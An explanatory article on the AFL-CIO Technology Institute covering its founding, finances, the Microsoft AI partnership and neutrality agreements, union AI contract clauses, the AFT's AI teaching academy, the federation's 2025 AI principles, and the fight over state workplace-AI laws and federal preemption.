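# The AFL-CIO Technology Institute and organized labor's stance on AI development

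## How the Technology Institute began and what it does (2019 to 2023)

The largest federation of labor unions in the United States is the AFL-CIO, short for American Federation of Labor and Congress of Industrial Organizations. In 2021 it launched the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a small nonprofit that studies how technology changes work. The institute tries to win workers and their unions a say in how companies and governments research, design and introduce technology. Unions call this "worker voice". The federation does not oppose AI as such. In December 2023 it announced a partnership with Microsoft, and in October 2025 it published eight principles for AI policy.

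Employers can use AI for tasks that people used to do, or to monitor, schedule and evaluate the workers who remain. AI also creates work, most visibly for the construction unions whose members build data centers. Unions in the same federation can therefore want different things from AI policy, so it matters whether a position belongs to the institute, the federation or a single union.

### What the federation can and cannot do

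The AFL-CIO is a federation of unions. Each member union, called an affiliate, sets its own policy and does its own collective bargaining, negotiating with employers over pay, conditions and workplace rules, including rules on technology. If a hospital wants to use software to decide how many nurses a ward needs, the nurses' union negotiates over it. The federation can lend that union an expert or lobby for a law, but it has no contract with the hospital.

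In 2023 the AFL-CIO counted 60 unions representing 12.5 million workers. By October 2025 it reported 63 unions and nearly 15 million workers. Most of the increase came from the Service Employees International Union, which has about two million members and rejoined in January 2025 after two decades outside the federation.

The AFL-CIO took in $131 million, paid out $27 million in grants, and had 459 employees in the year to June 2024, according to Candid's copy of its tax return, *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax*. The federation lobbies, campaigns in elections, and coordinates unions through state and local bodies and through departments for particular trades. NNCTA's *Amanda Ballantyne*, a profile of the institute's first director from the National Network for Critical Technology Assessment, credits the AFL-CIO with the largest training network outside the US military. The federation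 runs that network through allied organizations and partnerships, so it does not do all of the teaching itself.

The Hollywood writers' strike of 2023 illustrates how the roles of individual unions and the AFL-CIO differ. Screenwriters objected that studios might have them touch up text from ChatGPT. The Writers Guild struck, bargained and won contract limits on the studios' use of AI. The AFL-CIO cited the writers' complaint in an email to supporters as a reason for having a Technology Institute.

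### The 2019 commission

The idea for the institute came from the AFL-CIO Commission on the Future of Work and Unions, a group of union leaders from different sectors that reported in 2019. The commission's subjects included innovation, job loss, and employers' use of data and algorithms. In its job notice *Policy Advisor on Industrial and Tech Policy* (2023), the institute calls its creation "a core recommendation" of the commission.

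The AFL-CIO was fairly optimistic about technology when it launched the institute. SAG-AFTRA (2021), the union of actors and broadcasters, wrote when announcing an event that February that technology could make jobs worse, weaken workers' say and widen inequality, but that the AFL-CIO saw it as an opportunity for unions to help create good jobs and gain power for workers.

US labor law requires employers to bargain over pay, hours and working conditions, but employers often treat the choice of a new technology as theirs alone and bargain only over consequences such as layoffs or retraining. Unions therefore often get involved late, which is part of the reason for having an institute. Thomas Kochan, an MIT professor who developed a course for union leaders with the institute, gave this as the reason for the course. MIT Sloan quotes him as saying that worker representatives need to be involved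 "in the earliest design stages", and not only after others have made the key decisions.

By the time a local union negotiates with an employer, the software company has usually decided what its product measures and rewards. The local can negotiate over how one employer uses the product, but it has little hope of changing something that hundreds of employers buy. A national institute could in principle reach the software company, the university laboratory or the government funder earlier. A probably more practical reason for having one is that many affiliates are too small to hire their own AI specialists but can share a central staff.

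### Launch and legal form

According to InfluenceWatch, a site hostile to unions, the AFL-CIO announced on January 11, 2021 that it had hired Amanda Ballantyne to launch and lead the institute. Ballantyne has a law degree and had run the Main Street Alliance, a network of small-business owners. The federation now credits its president, Liz Shuler, with creating the institute. She was then secretary-treasurer, the second-ranking post, under Richard Trumka, who was president until his death in August 2021.

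The institute is a 501(c)(3), the US tax category for charities, while the federation is a 501(c)(5), the category for labor organizations. A charity can get foundation grants more easily, and its donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, but it may not campaign for candidates and may lobby only within limits. The institute reported no lobbying in its first tax filing, for the year to June 2022, which Siviq reproduces from government data. It reported lobbying two years later.

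The institute is legally separate from the federation but not separately controlled. Shuler is president of both, and Fred Redmond, the federation's secretary-treasurer, is the institute's treasurer. In its filing for the year to June 2024, also on Siviq, the institute counted none of its board's three voting members as independent under the tax authority's definition, which rules out people on the payroll of a related organization. Ballantyne's salary also came from related organizations. The institute is therefore unlikely to take a position that the federation's leaders oppose. Affiliates may disagree with those leaders, since they answer to their own members.

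### Money and staff

The institute grew quickly from a very small base. The table shows figures from the institute's tax filings alongside the federation's grants to it, which Grantable's *Afl-cio Technology Institute* compiles from tax records. Cause IQ's *AFL-CIO Technology Institute* provides the employee count for the middle year.

| Year to June | Revenue | Expenses | Employees | Grants from the AFL-CIO |
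|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $895,804 | $218,266 | 2 | $895,804 |
| 2023 | $3,572,196 | $1,256,215 | 5 | $1,600,000 |
| 2024 | $6,281,798 | $2,670,935 | 14 | $1,675,000 |

Revenue rose sevenfold in two years, and in each year the institute spent less than half of what it took in. By June 2024 it had net assets of $6.6 million, enough for about two and a half years of spending at that year's rate. Donors had restricted $3.95 million of this to particular purposes or periods, so the institute could freely use roughly one year's worth of spending. Its expenses were only about 2 percent of the federation's.

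The AFL-CIO provided all of the institute's money in the first year. After that, the sources are harder to trace. For the year to June 2024, the institute reported $5.34 million from "related organizations", but the federation's recorded grant for that year is $1.675 million. Some of the gap of about $3.66 million could exist because the two organizations recorded the same money in different years. Some could be money that outside donors gave to another arm of the federation, which then passed it on.

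At least one donor used such a route. In September 2023 the Ford Foundation approved $500,000 in core support for the Technology Institute and paid it through the Working for America Institute, the AFL-CIO's workforce-training nonprofit, which Ballantyne also headed. InfluenceWatch reports an earlier Ford grant of $250,000, paid the same way in July 2022. In September 2025 the foundation gave the Technology Institute another $250,000 directly. The whole $500,000 grant would fill less than a seventh of the gap.

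Another part of the same filing also points to large donors besides the federation. To show how much they depend on big contributors, charities must add up what each one gave beyond 2 percent of total support. The institute reported that sum as $8.4 million for its first three years, out of $9.9 million in contributions. The AFL-CIO's recorded grants over the period total $4.2 million, only about half of the $8.4 million. The rest seems to have come from other large contributors, but the public copies of the filings omit donors' names, so they don't show whether any technology company is among them.

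Affiliates have given the institute very little directly. Grantable's records show $20,000 over two years from UNITE HERE, which represents hotel and food-service workers, $15,000 from SAG-AFTRA and $7,000 from the stagehands' union. The plumbers' union paid $10,000 to sponsor a summit in January 2024 at CES, the consumer electronics trade show in Las Vegas. Affiliates also support the institute indirectly through the dues they pay to the federation.

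### Research and training

Staff costs made up about 70 percent of the institute's spending in the year to June 2024, and conferences and meetings another 12 percent. That fits an organization that mostly brings people together, advises unions and writes policy. The AFL-CIO has called it "the labor movement's think tank" and said it should help solve problems including biased algorithms, workers' privacy and retraining.

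The institute has also paid unions to do research. In the year to June 2023 it made five grants totaling $250,000. UNITE HERE, SAG-AFTRA and an Illinois body of the American Federation of Teachers each received $50,000 for what the institute labeled a "Platform Research Project". The institute made no grants the following year.

Universities supplied technical knowledge that unions mostly lack. The MIT course aimed to prepare local union leaders to discuss technology with employers. The institute also worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University in human-computer interaction, the study of how people use machines. Researchers there, including Jodi Forlizzi, also worked with UNITE HERE on the software that hotels use to direct housekeepers. Such projects appeal to unions because they bring workers into contact with people who design systems, not only with the managers who buy them.

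### Ballantyne's case to the federal government

Ballantyne also took the institute's argument to the federal government. SAG-AFTRA's *Amanda Ballantyne*, a speaker biography, lists her as a member of the National Artificial Intelligence Advisory Committee, a panel of outside experts that advises the president. The committee can only recommend policies, so her seat gave labor a chance to be heard but no vote on what the government did.

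In October 2023 Ballantyne took part in the Senate's AI Insight Forum on innovation, one of a series of closed meetings at which senators heard from technology executives, researchers and advocates. The institute says in its tax filings that it wants workers to take part in the research and development of new technologies and in government decisions about them. Ballantyne's main argument for this at the forum was that workers are the end users of workplace technology and know things about the work that developers do not.

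This is convincing as a claim about jobs. Written procedures and company data leave out much of what people do to get through a shift. For example, hotel software that ranks rooms by checkout time and by which guests are waiting might send a housekeeper back and forth between floors with a loaded cart. The housekeeper would notice the problem at once, but a developer who looks only at checkout times may never see it.

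It is less clear that the knowledge argument leads to a role for unions. Developers can learn much from interviews, user tests and records of how people use a product, and plenty of companies do this without a union. A union can add protection. A worker who explains every shortcut to a developer may be helping to automate the job or admitting to breaking a rule. Workers therefore have good reason to keep quiet unless someone has bargained for guarantees about their jobs and discipline. So the knowledge argument best supports worker voice when workers have something to lose by talking, which is probably quite often the case with workplace AI.

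The term "end user" is also ambiguous. The worker is the user of a drafting tool or diagnostic aid, but when software tracks productivity or recommends dismissals, the manager is the user and the worker is being monitored. The developer of such software may fully understand how it affects workers and still sell it because employers want it. More information would not resolve that conflict of interests, so unions would need bargaining power or a law.

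Workers can know their jobs well without understanding the technology. Kochan made this point about the MIT course, arguing that early involvement "requires building capacity among worker representatives". A housekeeper can say that a route makes no sense, but it takes some training to ask which data produced it, or whether the hotel could change the settings. The end-user argument depends on workers having this knowledge, and the institute's teaching and university projects are partly an attempt to provide it.

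In a review of its year, the AFL-CIO (2024) wrote that initiatives like the institute had "tremendous influence" during the Biden administration. The federation was judging its own work, and an advisory seat and an invitation to the Senate are stronger evidence of access than of influence.

### Leadership since Ballantyne

The institute's filing for the year to June 2024 still listed Ballantyne as executive director. By October 2025, when the federation published its AI principles, Ed Wytkind was interim executive director. According to SAG-AFTRA, Wytkind was on the senior staff team that managed the 2019 commission and later helped carry out its recommendations. Before that, Wytkind had been president of the AFL-CIO's Transportation Trades Department.

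The permanent successor was Lauren McFerran, a former chair of the National Labor Relations Board. Smith (2026) reported her appointment as the institute's executive director on February 23, 2026, in *Former NLRB Chairman Joins AFL-CIO Tech Institute*. The board is the federal agency that runs union elections and rules on whether employers and unions have broken labor law, including the duty to bargain.

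## The Microsoft partnership and what followed from it

The AFL-CIO and Microsoft announced their partnership in Washington on December 11, 2023, and called it the first between a labor organization and a technology company to focus on AI. It gave the Technology Institute a chance to bring workers' views to the company that designs the software before employers buy it. Microsoft was also the main backer of OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The two sides published only a joint announcement (Microsoft, 2023), not the agreement itself.

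### What Microsoft promised

The table separates the definite acts in the announcement from the parts that commit Microsoft only to talk or to lend general support.

| Subject | Definite acts | Dialogue or general support |
|---|---|---|
| AI education | Hold learning sessions from winter 2024, provide online material, and run workshops for particular occupations from 2024 through 2026 | Explore vocational education projects with the American Federation of Teachers |
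| Worker feedback | Host summits where workers and union leaders meet Microsoft's AI developers | Hear workers' concerns and ideas, with no stated duty to act on them |
| Policy and skills | Tailor LinkedIn's AI courses to the sectors most affected, and develop training with the Technology Institute | Support apprenticeships and public funding for vocational education |
| Organizing | Follow a neutrality framework when workers want to join an affiliate | Develop cooperative relations with unions |

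Most of the specific actions Microsoft promised are small. It gave dates for the sessions and workshops but no number of events or participants, so a few events would have fulfilled the promise. The feedback term comes closest to what the institute was founded to do, but it is also one of the loosest. Microsoft could listen to a complaint about a product, change nothing, and still comply. The term would have been much easier to check if it had required Microsoft to report back on what workers asked for and what the developers did about it.

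The partnership's policy goals are mostly about skills and don't include limits on automated management, the software that monitors, schedules or disciplines workers. Microsoft and unions can easily agree that the government should pay for more training, but they would probably find it harder to agree on what employers may do with Microsoft's products.

The announcement also cited two polls. In the AFL-CIO's, 70 percent of workers worried about being replaced by AI, and in Microsoft's, 70 percent would hand as much work as possible to AI to lighten their load. CoinGeek, which dates the AFL-CIO poll to August 2023, describes the worry more broadly as concern that AI would contribute to job losses and inequity. The two results are compatible, since a worker can want to hand tedious tasks to AI and still fear that the employer will then need fewer people. Whether AI lightens the load or eliminates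 the job depends largely on what the employer decides, which the polls don't measure.

### How neutrality works

Many US employers campaign against unions, which is legal as long as they don't threaten or punish workers. Workers usually decide whether to unionize in an election run by the National Labor Relations Board, and this process gives employers time to campaign and opportunities for delay. In May 2022, testers at the game studio Raven Software voted to join the Communications Workers of America (CWA), an AFL-CIO affiliate. According to CWA, the studio's owner, Activision, had repeatedly tried to delay that election.

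A neutrality agreement removes most of this contest. Microsoft and CWA signed one in June 2022, when Microsoft was trying to buy Activision Blizzard for $68.7 billion. Microsoft agreed to stay neutral and let union organizers into the workplace. Instead of a board election, workers sign a card or vote in a confidential ballot, and a neutral third party oversees the process. Disputes about the rules go to fast-track arbitration if the union and the company can't settle them (Microsoft, 2022).

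The 2022 agreement covered only Activision Blizzard and took effect 60 days after the purchase closed in October 2023. In return, Microsoft got CWA's support for approval of the purchase. Chris Shelton, CWA's president at the time, said the agreement had resolved the union's concerns.

ZeniMax, a game company that Microsoft already owned, fell outside that agreement, but Microsoft treated ZeniMax workers much the same way under general labor principles it had published earlier in June 2022. About 300 ZeniMax testers organized, a third party confirmed that a majority wanted the union, and Microsoft recognized it on January 3, 2023. A CWA spokesperson told Fortune (2023) that the company had "definitely stood by their word".

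The December 2023 framework extends neutrality to organizing by any AFL-CIO affiliate. In CWA's *ZeniMax Workers Reach Agreement with Microsoft on Contractors and AI*, Claude Cummings Jr., Shelton's successor at CWA, called the framework a roadmap for groups of workers that CWA's own agreement did not cover. But the public terms include no arbitration or workplace access, so outsiders can't tell whether an affiliate could enforce the framework as CWA can enforce its narrower agreement.

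The wider framework is also harder to connect to new unions. By mid-2025 CWA counted more than 2,000 Microsoft workers who had joined under neutrality, but they worked in video games, and CWA credited its own neutrality agreement. Microsoft had no unions among its core US engineers or corporate staff in March 2024, according to the technology news site GeekWire. In its 2022 principles, the company said it hoped employees would never need to organize to have a dialogue with its leaders.

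Neutrality applies to Microsoft only as an employer. It does not directly help a call-center worker whose company buys a Microsoft tool, and far more people work for Microsoft's customers than for Microsoft. Neutrality also does not guarantee a contract, since the two sides still have to bargain for one after Microsoft recognizes the union.

### The 2024 summit

In March 2024, Microsoft hosted a two-day AI Labor Summit with the AFL-CIO that ended at Microsoft's headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Shuler and Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, took part. Other guests included leaders of unions for teachers, electrical workers, public employees, communications workers, nurses and entertainment workers. The organizers closed the event to the press and public.

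When asked how workers' feedback would influence products, Smith gave GeekWire one early example. Microsoft was working with the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) to automate routine tasks, such as turning Word documents into PowerPoint presentations, so that teachers could spend more time with children. Teachers may well want this, but so would nearly anyone who uses office software, and schools lose nothing by it. The example therefore says little about whether Microsoft would change a product against its customers' wishes.

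Shuler's example was more difficult. Unions worry that hospitals will use AI to assign more patients to each nurse. If a hospital buys software partly to save on staff, a nurse who objects to it is also objecting to one of its selling points. Neither side has published what the summit concluded about cases like this. Shuler said no disagreements with Microsoft had come up yet, but that the two sides were just getting started.

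### The AI clause at ZeniMax

CWA had already reached an agreement with Microsoft on AI before the December 2023 announcement. The ZeniMax testers were bargaining their first contract, and their tentative AI agreement was recent news when Cummings spoke at the event, so it can't have resulted from the partnership.

The clause requires ZeniMax to notify the union when the company's use of AI may affect members' work, and to bargain over the effects if the union asks, according to the announcement by CODE-CWA, the union's campaign to organize technology and game workers. For example, if the studio wanted to use a tool that plays through game levels and files bug reports, the union could ask to negotiate over retraining, workloads, or whether managers may compare testers' performance with the tool's.

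The union probably couldn't veto the tool, because the duty is to bargain over its effects, not over the decision to use it. US employers often accept that duty anyway. The union mainly gains earlier involvement, since the word "may" should bring it in before the harm has happened. The company still makes the first judgment about whether a tool could affect anyone, and it might give no notice if it underestimates the effect.

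ZeniMax also agreed that its uses of AI must be fair, reliable and safe, private and secure, inclusive, transparent, and accountable. Microsoft already had the same six principles for its own AI work. The union succeeded in getting them into an agreement with the employer, though an arbitrator would have a lot of discretion in interpreting words as general as "fair."

The clause stayed tentative for about 18 months while the two sides negotiated pay and the rest of the contract. Members voted to authorize a strike over the stalled talks, and two months later the union had a tentative contract, according to PC Gamer's *ZeniMax QA union reaches a tentative contract agreement with Microsoft*. The union and Microsoft announced it on May 30, 2025, and members ratified it in June. The contract, which incorporated the AI agreement, was Microsoft's first with a union in the United States, according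 to Engadget's *ZeniMax and Microsoft ratify union agreement* (2025). The timing suggests that the strike vote helped, although the two sides might have been close to a deal anyway.

Raven's testers ratified a contract in August 2025, and just over 60 Blizzard testers in New York and Texas ratified one with AI rules in January 2026. The largest deal came in September 2026, when nearly 1,900 Blizzard workers ratified contracts. Cartoon Brew's *Nearly 1,900 Blizzard Workers Ratify First Union Contracts* reported that these contracts include AI guardrails, and PC Gamer's *Blizzard must now 'discuss, evaluate, and bargain' its AI usage* reported that the company has to bargain with its developers over how it uses AI. Grayson (2026), in *After Years Of Company Stalling, Blizzard Workers Win Mega-Contract*, blamed the company for how long the deal took.

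Neutrality made it easier for these workers to form unions, and CWA later negotiated the clauses on AI. The AFL-CIO was not a party to those negotiations.

### The teachers' academy

The partnership more plausibly contributed to the National Academy for AI Instruction, a training center in New York City that the AFT, a teachers' union, launched in July 2025. Truthout's *The Labor Movement Is Divided Over How to Deal With AI* reported that AFT president Randi Weingarten traces the idea to the 2023 partnership between Microsoft and the AFL-CIO. The academy belongs to the AFT, not to the AFL-CIO or the Technology Institute.

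The academy has a budget of $23 million over five years. Microsoft is providing $12.5 million, OpenAI $10 million and Anthropic $500,000, according to the World Socialist Web Site's *AFT President Weingarten’s AI “safety standard” is a corporatist pact with Microsoft* (2026). The academy aims to train 400,000 educators. That is less than $60 each, so most will presumably get fairly short courses.

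Critics on the left object first to the training's funding, because the companies that pay for it also want schools to buy their products, and teachers who learn AI on those products may go on to use them in class. Roy Bahat, the venture capitalist whom Truthout credits with first proposing the academy, wrote that its lessons might carry over to training people in other occupations. Critics thought this made teachers look like test subjects. Lois Weiner, a writer and teacher union activist, told Truthout that union leaders had made such decisions "without informed debate with union members". Trevor Griffey, a labor historian and an officer of an AFT local in California, argued that the national union was spending too much effort on helping teachers adapt to AI and too little on building their power in school districts.

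Weingarten replies that the union approached the companies: "We went to them, they didn't come to us." She told Education Week (2025) that the academy would keep teachers, not the technology, at the center of instruction. Teachers will encounter AI in their classrooms whether or not the union trains them, and a union course can cover safety and privacy as well as how to use the tools.

The union's later conduct is some evidence against the charge that the money bought its support. In May 2026 Weingarten called for a ban on student-facing AI in elementary schools, a position an AI company would be unlikely to pay for. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the AFT's New York City affiliate, supported the city's one-year ban on student use of AI. This doesn't answer Weiner's objection, which is about who made the decision and would apply even if the academy turned out well.

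The National Academy for AI Instruction also produced and published the *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026), an agreement that binds Microsoft. Weingarten and Smith signed it on September 7, 2026. It bars Microsoft from training AI models on data from students or educators, except for safety and security, and prohibits companion features designed to make students emotionally dependent. School districts can ask Microsoft to write the protections into their own contracts, and can then enforce them and seek damages.

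The agreement covers only products "primarily designed and marketed" for education, not general-purpose ones. The World Socialist Web Site reads this as excluding Microsoft 365, Copilot and Teams, which schools use every day. That seems right for the ordinary office versions but less certain for versions that Microsoft builds for schools. The agreement lasts two years, and Microsoft can withdraw with 60 days' notice, but the ban on training with data it has already collected is permanent.

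The bans on automated grading and discipline are rules that the academy will teach to educators, which makes them weaker than they may sound. Microsoft's own duty is to allow for human review of decisions made by the tools the agreement covers.

Outside experts had mixed views of the agreement. Elizabeth Laird of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said it went beyond what the law requires and would help districts too small to negotiate with a technology company (Gecker, 2026, *Microsoft commits to sweeping AI privacy rules for students*). Josh Golin of Fairplay, a children's online safety group, worried that schools would treat good privacy terms as a reason to use AI. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic were still discussing their own agreements with the AFT, and Google had not said whether it would offer similar protections.

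### The partnership as a model

Some of the labor press welcomed the 2023 deal as a victory. Philip Freeman, a research trainee at the European Trade Union Institute, was more skeptical in Social Europe's *AFL-CIO/Microsoft AI partnership*. Freeman considered the deal a significant step because it dealt with the quality of jobs as well as their number. But Freeman wrote that it was not a collective agreement, and apparently not any other binding contract, so it would depend on Microsoft's goodwill. If the company changed its attitude to unions, the AFL-CIO might have no remedy. Freeman advised European unions to build their own AI expertise and to rely mainly on collective bargaining.

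Employers paid more attention to neutrality. In *Microsoft-AFL-CIO AI Partnership Includes Pathbreaking Union Neutrality Pledge*, the HR Policy Association, which represents senior personnel executives at large companies, called the pledge perhaps the broadest by a major American company. It suggested that working with unions early might help Microsoft avoid labor disputes as it tried to lead in AI. GeekWire said Microsoft could also contrast itself with rivals such as Amazon in front of regulators and politicians friendly to labor. These are good reasons for Microsoft to keep its promises, but they depend on how much Microsoft values unions' goodwill at the time.

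Freeman's advice looks better in light of what happened next. CWA won a neutrality agreement in 2022, when it could have hindered Microsoft's $68.7 billion purchase. When it won the ZeniMax contract, it had a legal right to bargain and had held a strike vote. The AFT negotiated over privacy while the country's two largest school districts were restricting AI. In each case, an affiliate had something that Microsoft wanted or feared. As far as the public record shows, the federation put less pressure on Microsoft in the 2023 talks, and it got looser terms. Still, the partnership required little of labor, and if Weingarten is right about the academy's origins, it helped lead to a stronger agreement.

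The clearest imitation of the partnership so far is Microsoft's own agreement with Australia's national union federation, signed in January 2026 (Swan, 2026). At the launch of the American partnership, Smith declined to preach to other companies but suspected that they would "be quick to follow" a success. Microsoft and OpenAI have since made agreements with the building trades, but those are about construction and training.

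As of December 2026, there is no public record of a second AI Labor Summit, a renewal of the partnership, or a product change that Microsoft or the AFL-CIO attributes to it. Any of these could have happened privately, since the first summit was closed and the agreement is unpublished. The two organizations still work together. In October 2026, the World Socialist Web Site described the AFL-CIO as a labor partner in Microsoft Elevate, the company's $4 billion program to bring its software and AI training into schools. The workshops announced in 2023 were due to run only through 2026.

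## The 2025 AI principles and the fight over state laws

The Microsoft partnership covered training and union organizing but not limits on automated management. On October 15, 2025, the AFL-CIO set out the limits it wants in eight principles for AI. The principles are not binding, so unions still have to negotiate them into contracts or persuade legislators to enact them. Unions expect to win such laws mainly in the states, so the AFL-CIO has fought repeated federal attempts to override state AI laws.

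### What the principles ask for

The table sorts the AFL-CIO's principles by who would have to do most of the work.

| Mainly responsible | Principle | Main demands |
|---|---|---|
| Employers | Labor rights and bargaining | Negotiate over new technology, give advance notice of job cuts, and don't use AI to obstruct organizing |
| Employers | Workplace guardrails | Disclose data collection and get consent, test systems, have a human review automated decisions, and allow appeals |
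| Employers and AI developers | Transparency and accountability | Explain decisions in plain language and accept legal liability for harm |
| AI developers | Copyright | Get consent from creative workers, and pay them, before training AI on their work |
| AI developers and government | Worker voice in research | Include workers and unions in publicly funded AI research |
| Government | Training | Use apprenticeships and joint labor-management programs |
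| Government | Procurement | Refuse to buy unsafe AI, and negotiate with public employees before introducing it |
| Government | Civil rights and democracy | Bar discriminatory algorithms and penalize uses of AI that undermine elections |

Some of these principles would be big changes. American employers can generally monitor work on their own equipment without asking workers, but the AFL-CIO wants workers to have to opt in to monitoring. It also wants workers to be able to use their professional judgment to override an AI system without retaliation, especially where lives are at stake. Other parts are loosely drafted. For example, the federation wrote that harmful AI systems "must be held liable", which presumably means the companies that build or use them.

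The principles have some support in both parties. A group of lawmakers asked the administration to put worker protections into federal AI policy and purchasing, according to *Kelly, Fitzpatrick Lead Bipartisan Letter Backing AFL-CIO AI Principles to Protect Workers*, from Sen. Kelly's office.

### The principles in a warehouse

Suppose a warehouse buys software that sets shifts and disciplines pickers, the workers who collect items for orders. It logs every scan and issues a warning to anyone who falls below a target rate. One night a conveyor jams, a picker waits 20 minutes for it to restart, and the software issues the picker a warning for a slow shift.

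Under the AFL-CIO's principles, the warehouse would have had several chances to prevent this. It would first have told the pickers what data the software collects and why, and asked for their consent. It would have tested the software before relying on it, perhaps on records of old shifts, and might have noticed that the software can't distinguish a jammed conveyor from a slow worker. A supervisor would have reviewed the warning. If the supervisor missed the problem, the picker could have appealed without fear of retaliation, as with a bad schedule. If the pickers had a union, it would have negotiated over the target rate and whether to let the software discipline anyone at all.

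Consent is probably the weakest of these protections. A picker who needs the job will usually agree to whatever the employer proposes, and the AFL-CIO doesn't say what should happen to a picker who refuses. A union can refuse on behalf of everyone, which takes the pressure off individuals, but only about 6 percent of private-sector workers in the United States belong to one.

The AFL-CIO wants a human to review automated decisions, with no exception for minor ones. Taken literally, this would require a supervisor with 300 pickers to check every shift assignment every week. A busy supervisor would probably approve them all unread, so the review would protect nobody. A workable law has to limit required review to the decisions that matter most.

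### Employers' objections

Employers object mainly to the cost. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed two of the state's 2026 workplace AI bills over compliance costs and potential penalties, according to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026).

Companies that operate in many states also worry about conflicting rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted. It estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reported. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue that CCIA expects from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about adoption and productivity.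 It also covers state AI laws as a whole, so it is of little use to a legislator weighing the cost of having a supervisor check dismissals.

Unions and their allies reply that the conflicting rules don't exist. In Demand Progress' *Opposition to the Great American AI Act* (2026), a joint letter to Congress, more than 100 signatories including the AFT, CWA and the Service Employees International Union wrote that states had passed very few regulatory AI bills and had deliberately harmonized them. The AFL-CIO had told Congress in November 2025 that about 40 states had passed AI legislation. Both claims can be true, since many AI laws deal with subjects like deepfakes and put no duties on employers such as warehouses. So CCIA's count probably overstates the burden on employers today. But the objection about conflicting rules will get stronger if unions succeed, because they want many more states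 to regulate workplace AI, and those states' laws may differ.

A third objection is that the feared job losses haven't happened. *15 million workers vs. Big Tech's AI rush*, Axios' report on the principles, noted that as of October 2025 the Yale Budget Lab had found no clear disruption of the labor market in the nearly three years since ChatGPT's launch. That finding is a reason for caution about measures aimed at mass layoffs, but it has little bearing on the picker, who can get an unfair warning even when jobs are plentiful.

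### Why unions look to the states

Congress has passed no general law on workplace AI, and unions have more influence in some state capitals than in Washington. State laws also cover workers who have no union. But federal labor law already overrides most state rules on private-sector bargaining, so a state can require notice or human review but generally can't order a private warehouse to negotiate with a union over AI.

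In summer 2025, the AFL-CIO set up a task force of its state bodies to push for state and local laws. Its co-chairs are Lorena Gonzalez, president of the California Federation of Labor Unions, and Chrissy Lynch, president of the Massachusetts AFL-CIO. The campaign also reaches states where Democrats do not dominate. Labor leaders from Iowa, Georgia and North Carolina joined Shuler at an event in Sacramento, according to the AFL-CIO's *Labor Leaders Call on State Governments to Protect Workers from AI*.

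The biggest success so far came in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7, a bill on automated discipline and firing, in October 2025, but signed a new version, SB 947, on September 30, 2026. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) sponsored SB 947 with the Teamsters. Shuler praised the result on behalf of the AFL-CIO and said it came despite "a massive corporate lobbying campaign".

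SB 947 bars employers from relying solely on AI to discipline or fire workers. If they rely "primarily" on it, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision with other information, such as a manager's evaluation or the personnel file. The employer must also give the worker written notice, a description of the data used, and the name of someone who can explain the decision, according to *California signs No Robo Bosses Act limiting AI firings* (2026), a post on the blog Bot Mutiny that relays CNBC's reporting.

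This would help the picker, because a supervisor who had to find other evidence for the warning would probably hear about the conveyor. It would help less if the personnel file consisted mostly of earlier warnings from the same software. The warehouse might also argue that the software was only one of several factors, and so not the primary one. The law is much narrower than the AFL-CIO's principles. It covers only discipline and dismissal, so it would not help a picker who got a bad schedule. But it largely avoids the problem of reviewing everything, because even a large warehouse disciplines far fewer people than it schedules.

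Newsom signed a second bill from the state federation, SB 951, on the same day. California already required advance notice of mass layoffs, and employers must now add information about AI when it "wholly or substantially" causes the job losses. Other new laws restrict software that infers workers' emotions and ban surveillance technology in workplace bathrooms.

### The federal fight over preemption

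Preemption means a federal law overrides state laws on the same subject. For unions, the worst form of preemption would remove state AI laws without replacing them.

In 2025, Republicans in Congress included a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws in their budget bill. In a joint letter of June 18, the AFL-CIO (2025) and other unions told senators that states were "our last line of defense" against harms such as algorithmic firing. On June 30, the AFL-CIO urged senators to strike the moratorium and to reject a compromise that would have cut it to five years. The Senate struck the moratorium the next day by 99 votes to 1.

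The Senate was less united than the margin suggests. Even Ted Cruz, who had championed the moratorium, voted to strike it after the compromise collapsed. By November, supporters were trying to add preemption to the annual defense bill, which Congress nearly always passes.

In a November 20 letter, the AFL-CIO urged House members to oppose any such provision. It called the new attempt, so soon after the Senate vote, "outrageous", and cited a Gallup poll in which 80 percent of adults wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security "even if it means developing AI capabilities more slowly". The poll is good evidence that the public wants rules, but not that it wants states to write them, since someone who agreed with Gallup's statement could still prefer one national law.

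The defense bill's sponsors left preemption out of the text they released on December 7. State legislators and attorneys general had also objected, so it is hard to say how much the unions' opposition mattered.

President Trump then acted without Congress. Under his executive order of December 11, 2025, a task force at the Justice Department is to contest state AI laws in court, and states whose laws are "onerous" lose access to some federal broadband money. The president can't repeal a state law by executive order, so the government has to win in court or make states reluctant to legislate. California evidently went ahead anyway. In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard".

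Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, made the next attempt on June 4, 2026, when they released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. The draft would have blocked state laws on the development of AI models for three years but let states keep regulating how people use AI, including through labor protections. In return, the largest developers would have faced outside audits twice a year, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). The sponsors wanted more uniform rules, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). SHRM (2026), an association of human resources professionals, welcomed the draft as a contribution to "clarity for employers".

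The presidents of two affiliates, the AFT and the flight attendants' union, responded with a "Hard no" and called the draft a giveaway to the AI industry in the AFT's *Union Leaders Urge Congress to Reject the Great American AI Act*. The AFT said their statement echoed one from the AFL-CIO, so the federation evidently opposed the draft too.

On its face, the draft would have spared the kind of workplace law that unions were pursuing. SB 947, for example, regulates how employers use software, not how developers build it. The joint letter with the AFT, CWA and the service employees, sent two weeks after the draft came out, argued that the distinction would not hold. A company usually has to train a model differently to stop it from doing something dangerous, so companies could challenge almost any rule about a model's behavior as a rule about development. A state attorney general with a small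 budget might then decide not to go to court.

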